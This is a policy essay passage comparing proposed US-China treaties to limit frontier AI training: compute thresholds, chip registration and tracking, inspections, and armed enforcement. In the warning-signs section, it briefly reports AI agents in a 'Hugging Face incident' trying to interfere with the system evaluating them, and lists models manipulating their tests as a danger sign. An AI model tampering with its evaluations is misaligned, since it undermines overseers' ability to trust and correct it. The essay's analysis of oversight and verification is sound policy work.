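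To find out which rule applies, an inspector would estimate the size of a run:

operations = number of chips × useful speed of each chip × running time

The draft measures chips against Nvidia's H100, which can perform 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Many developers train at 8-bit precision, which is twice as fast, but the authors assume that a chip does useful work only half of the time. The useful speed is then again about 989 trillion, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴, operations per second. If a company uses 1,000 H100s for ten days, or 864,000 seconds, the size of the run is

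1,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 864,000 ≈ 8.5 × 10²³.

If the company is training a new model, it needs both inspectors' approval. If it is improving a model that existed before the agreement, the run is illegal because it exceeds 10²³ operations. Two more days would take the run past 10²⁴ operations and make it illegal in either case.

A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. Inspectors who visited once a month could easily miss that, so the draft requires continuous monitoring.

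### Limits on chips and research

Any connected or co-located cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would also need the Technical Body's approval before anyone moved chips.

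The Technical Body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This is feasible because only a few companies control the main steps of production.

Controlling chips would not be enough, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations would match what a run of 10²⁴ achieves today after about four years, since 3⁴ is 81. Sixteen H100s can complete a run of 10²² in about a week, and the draft would not require anyone to report it.

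The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, including research on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run across many sites. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work, but research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. The authors call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and defend them only because they see no other way to keep the limits on computation effective.

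They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials could interview such people, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and satellites cannot detect new ideas. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to verify. If the ban only halved the usual rate of improvement, the four years in the example above would become eight.

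### How two rivals could check each other

Each state would run its own verification using its intelligence services, so neither would have to rely on the Technical Body's conclusions. The Technical Body would have to give both states everything it collected. Neither state could interfere with the other's satellites or hide relevant sites from them. People who reported violations could claim asylum abroad with their families.

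The table shows the main methods for checking chips and how developed they were in 2025, based on Scher and colleagues' assessment.

| Method | What it would achieve | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of buildings, power lines and heat | Finds large data centres | In use |
| Sales records and compulsory registration | Shows who bought chips | Available, but misses smuggled chips |
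| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Confirms that chips are present or switched off | Routine at nuclear sites |
| Slow connections between chips | Lets chips run existing models but makes large training runs impractical | Feasible with the training methods of 2025 |
| Repeating some of the declared work | Tests whether the operator described it truthfully | Needs development |
| Controls built into chips | Reports or limits a chip's use from a distance | Probably two to five years from withstanding a capable state |

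The estimate for built-in controls dates from 2024, but the authors knew of no significant progress since then. Until such controls exist, inspectors would have to work inside data centres. Operators would have to switch off any AI hardware whose use the inspectors could not verify.

Chatham House argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, while the United States sees no reason to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate by itself. The draft is meant to reduce the intrusion by letting inspectors use more automated methods at sensitive sites and forbidding them to take data away. It would still let American inspectors read a Chinese company's training code.

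However, verifying a ban exposes fewer secrets than supervising competition does. The draft would prohibit frontier training, so inspectors would mostly need to confirm that large clusters were running old models. The code they read would come from training runs smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-V3. A rival could learn much more by inspecting a company that was still allowed to build the best model it could.

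The draft's rules for suspected violations have a serious flaw. A government would have to open a suspicious site within 24 hours of the Council calling for a "challenge inspection", but the Council could call for one only by consensus. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. The draft could adopt a similar rule, under which an inspection requested by either power would go ahead unless both agreed to drop it.

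Scher and colleagues also describe how the two governments could build up to a full agreement. The governments might begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. Later they could give advance notice of large training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. They would test the verification methods together before the ban took effect. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on would fit an early stage of this plan.

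### Enforcement and withdrawal

A state accused of breaking the rules would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then require closer monitoring, demand that the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take "protective actions". These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

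A member could withdraw after giving a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its registered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would also remain a possible target of protective actions. A government that left to race would be unlikely to hand over its chips first, so in practice the clause would identify as a threat any departing state that kept them.

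The authors suggest ways to make it harder to leave the agreement. Each state could install switches that permanently disable the other's chips, or both could keep important clusters in third countries that could confiscate them. New chips could also be designed to stop working without regular permission from several governments. All of these would have to be in place before a crisis. The switches would also let either government cripple the other's AI industry by mistake or in an unrelated dispute.

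### States that stay out

A country outside the agreement could cause problems without building superintelligence itself. MIRI expects that researchers might move there to continue banned work, and that that country's companies might undercut competitors that have to pay for inspections. Members would also have to spend money monitoring it, which might discourage small countries from joining while many others were still outside.

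The proposed incentives include access to the coalition's computing clusters, technical help and a lower share of the costs for poorer countries. Non-members would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and members could ban imports of their AI services. Researchers who moved abroad to do prohibited work would risk arrest, and those who stayed could get funding for safer projects.

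MIRI wants its draft agreement to have at least as much support as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left before testing one. Scher and colleagues regard a single superintelligence as about as dangerous as a full nuclear war, so four exceptions would be too many for this agreement.

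MIRI answers that a state outside the agreement could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time without chips. Such a state might find methods that need far fewer chips, but MIRI thinks this would take many years. That seems reasonable, because the threefold yearly improvement came from a worldwide industry with enormous computing power, and an isolated laboratory would probably progress more slowly.

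This is a good argument for proceeding without Iran or North Korea, but not for proceeding without the United States or China, because the coalition MIRI has in mind includes both.

### An international agency and a chip agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that governments supervise frontier training rather than stop it. Companies would first have to tell their government about planned runs. As models became more dangerous, companies would have to submit risk assessments and eventually get approval before training or release. Data centres would report how customers used their chips. An auditor could check these reports by sending puzzles to chips chosen at random. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run.

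An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check whether each country's system met common standards. Belfield suggests it could grow out of the network of government testing bodies. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would support the agency by preventing countries without a certified system from importing advanced chips. Companies and governments in the United States and allied countries could also combine their frontier training in one secure project.

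The design relies on frontier models remaining extremely expensive. Belfield wrote that a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ operations and as much power as a city of a million people. Only a handful of companies could afford such a run, and governments would find it hard to overlook. Under his plan, the threshold for supervision would rise over time so that it covered only the largest runs. Scher and colleagues worry more about small runs becoming dangerous, and expect their limits might have to fall. Belfield accepts that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken the case for his plan.

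The chip agreement could appeal to Beijing because certification might give China a legal way to buy chips that American controls now block. MIRI's draft also allows chip sales between members, but only after China has given up frontier development. The United States would have to value inspections in China more than its lead in computing power.

The allied project could make that bargain harder to reach. In Belfield's plan, agreements with adversaries come in the last of the project's five phases. Until then, China would see the United States and its allies concentrating their best chips and researchers in one place. If China expected the project to produce superintelligence, the trust dilemma would push it to race, although Belfield argues that a joint project would be less adversarial than one run by a single country or by large technology companies. Governments could avoid this problem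 by setting up the agency and the chip agreement without the joint project.

Certifying national regulators is less intrusive than sending rival inspectors into data centres, and it may be less convincing for the same reason. A Chinese regulator answers to the same leadership that wants Chinese companies to succeed, and an American regulator could come under similar pressure from a president who wanted to win the AI race. The certifying agency would need to inspect some sites itself to know whether a certificate was reliable.

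### Warning signs and brakes

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a narrower pact. The two governments would not have to agree on how fast AI should develop, or on surveillance and censorship. They would agree in advance on signs that dangerous capabilities were approaching faster than safeguards, and on which development steps would then slow or pause. Possible signs include:

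- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research without human direction;
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests;
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities;
- unusual increases in the use of computing power.

There is some support for the premise that the two countries could agree on this much. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds that several jurisdictions are converging on rules that call for pre-release tests for the gravest dangers and prompt reports of serious incidents. A column in Jewish World Review argues that Chinese officials already take the risks seriously but suspect that talk of AI safety is meant to hold China back. A pact that slowed both countries under the same conditions would be easier to defend against that suspicion than export controls are.

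Wagman replaces trust with the fear of getting caught. Perfect verification is impossible, so the aim is to make cheating detectable and costly enough that each government prefers to comply. Suppose a government gains g if it cheats successfully and loses L if the other side catches it, which happens with probability d. Cheating is a bad bet if dL is greater than (1 − d)g, or

d > g / (g + L).

To deter cheating, the chance of detection must be above 50% if the penalty equals the gain, but only above 10% if the penalty is nine times the gain. No penalty would deter a government that expected superintelligence to make it immune to punishment. This is a good reason to slow development early, as Wagman recommends, while each further step still brings only a modest advantage.

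Several of the signs are hard for a foreign government to observe. A satellite can detect a new data centre but not how much of a company's research is done by AI. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies. Wagman thinks they could help, but points out that they would not by themselves show Washington what Beijing was doing. The pact would need many of the same inspections as MIRI's draft, and they would have to cover frontier models still in development.

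Negotiators would also have to define the signs precisely. Wagman describes the agents in the Hugging Face incident as trying to interfere with the system evaluating them, which resembles one of the proposed signs. If the pact had been in force in July, it might have required an immediate pause. China could reasonably ask whether its companies had to stop because an American model had misbehaved. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests a related approach in which developers would have to show their own governments that a model will not cross agreed red lines. The approach would also set early-warning thresholds below those lines.

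Wagman separately used financial regulation as a model in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (May 2026). The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, sends experts to assess countries and imposes consequences on those that fall short. It did this without waiting decades for governments to ratify a treaty. A similar system for AI could offer market access in return for compliance. Wagman calls an understanding between the United States and China "essential, but not sufficient", and would add a broader coalition such as the G20.

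The FATF is a promising model for bringing in smaller states, but a weaker one for restraining the United States and China. It has publicly listed dozens of countries for weak controls on money laundering, but never either of those two. A listed country risks losing business with foreign banks, and no comparable threat would work as well against the United States, because it issues the dollar.

### Secret projects and cheaper training

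A secret project could defeat any of these agreements, so it matters how large a cluster a government could hide. The table combines the speed from the worked example with Scher and colleagues' 2025 judgements about detection.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How easily others could find the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easily |
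| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | With difficulty below about this size |
| 16 | 2 years | The draft does not require registration |

A government could buy 1,000 H100s for about $31 million at 2025 prices and hide them in an ordinary industrial building. It might also use smuggled chips that do not appear in official sales records. Scher and colleagues thought smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

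Such a project could break the draft's limit in less than two weeks, but it would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for frontier models. The low limit therefore leaves a safety margin. A government that wanted to match the best existing models quickly would need a much larger cluster, which the other power would have a good chance of finding.

The margin disappears if training keeps needing less computation. After three years of threefold improvements, the hidden cluster could reach the same level of ability in about six weeks. A single discovery could speed this up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven. They concede that a different approach to AI might need so little computing power that their agreement could not control it.

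In November 2025, Scher and colleagues claimed only that the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it at once, and by December 2026 none had. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research substantially. Wagman notes that by September 2026, Amodei was citing the acceleration of AI-assisted AI development as a reason to slow down. If models that already exist can do much of this research, inspectors would have to check what people use them for as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues did not know whether anyone could do that reliably.

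Delay therefore harms all three designs, but it harms Wagman's least because that design does not depend on a fixed amount of computation. Governments could start by registering large clusters and tracking new chips, which would help enforce any later agreement, whether it is a ban, a licensing system or a conditional pause.

### The risk of armed enforcement

An agreement that permits military strikes could cause the kind of war it is meant to prevent. The draft lets a member act before the Council judges the evidence, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Because the Council decides by consensus, it could not condemn an American or Chinese strike without the attacker's consent. States outside the agreement would not have promised to refrain from retaliating, and the UN Charter overrides any conflicting treaty.

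Scher and colleagues reply that governments would consider force whether or not a treaty mentioned it. They argue that an explicit clause warns potential violators more clearly and lets the agreement limit the use of force. The draft forbids members from using an attack to take territory or change a government, and requires them to stop once the threat has gone. They cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet cyberattack and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents.

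In all these cases, strong states attacked a country that had no nuclear weapons. These precedents make protective actions more believable against a small outsider than against the United States or China. Between the two powers, the agreement would have to rely on early detection and on each side's wish to avoid a race.

Mistaken intelligence is another danger. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. A data centre is harder to judge from outside than a missile site, because its operator can use the same building to train a prohibited model or to answer customers' questions. The risk would be lower if members had to request an inspection first and could strike only if the suspected state refused. But this would give a violator up to a day to continue, which could matter with a very large cluster.

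### Rule by two states over the rest

Under MIRI's draft, an amendment would take effect as soon as the United States and China agreed to it, and it would bind every other member without its consent. Under the NPT, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Other governments could recommend changes to MIRI's agreement, but the Council would not have to adopt them, and a government that left in protest would have to give up its chip clusters. The draft compares its Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 members.

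The two powers could also use their position to favour themselves. They would appoint, and could dismiss, the head of the Technical Body, who would decide which large training runs counted as safe exceptions. If Washington and Beijing both wanted an exception for their own projects, no other member could stop them. A country such as India, which has long objected to the NPT's unequal treatment of states, would have good reason to object to this too.

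Scher and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the Council small. AI changes quickly, and an agreement is easier to update when few governments have to approve each change. The United States and China also lead the technology, so no agreement could work against the wishes of either. The authors expect other powerful states, and those with leverage over AI development, to negotiate for seats before they join. The Netherlands and South Korea might succeed, but Kenya or Peru probably would not.

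Most countries already have little say over American and Chinese AI development. The draft would at least let any member raise a concern about another's conduct and expect an explanation within five days. A government might reasonably accept an unequal agreement if the alternative were an unrestrained race between the United States and China.

But the need for speed justifies only the Council's power to change technical limits, such as the number of operations or the size of a registered cluster, which may need adjusting within days. It does not justify the Council's power over rules about who governs the agreement or when members may use force. The draft could let the two powers adjust the technical limits and require a vote of all members on everything else, including exceptions for the powers' own projects. Chip suppliers are best placed to ask for this change, because the controls on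 production would need their cooperation from the first day.
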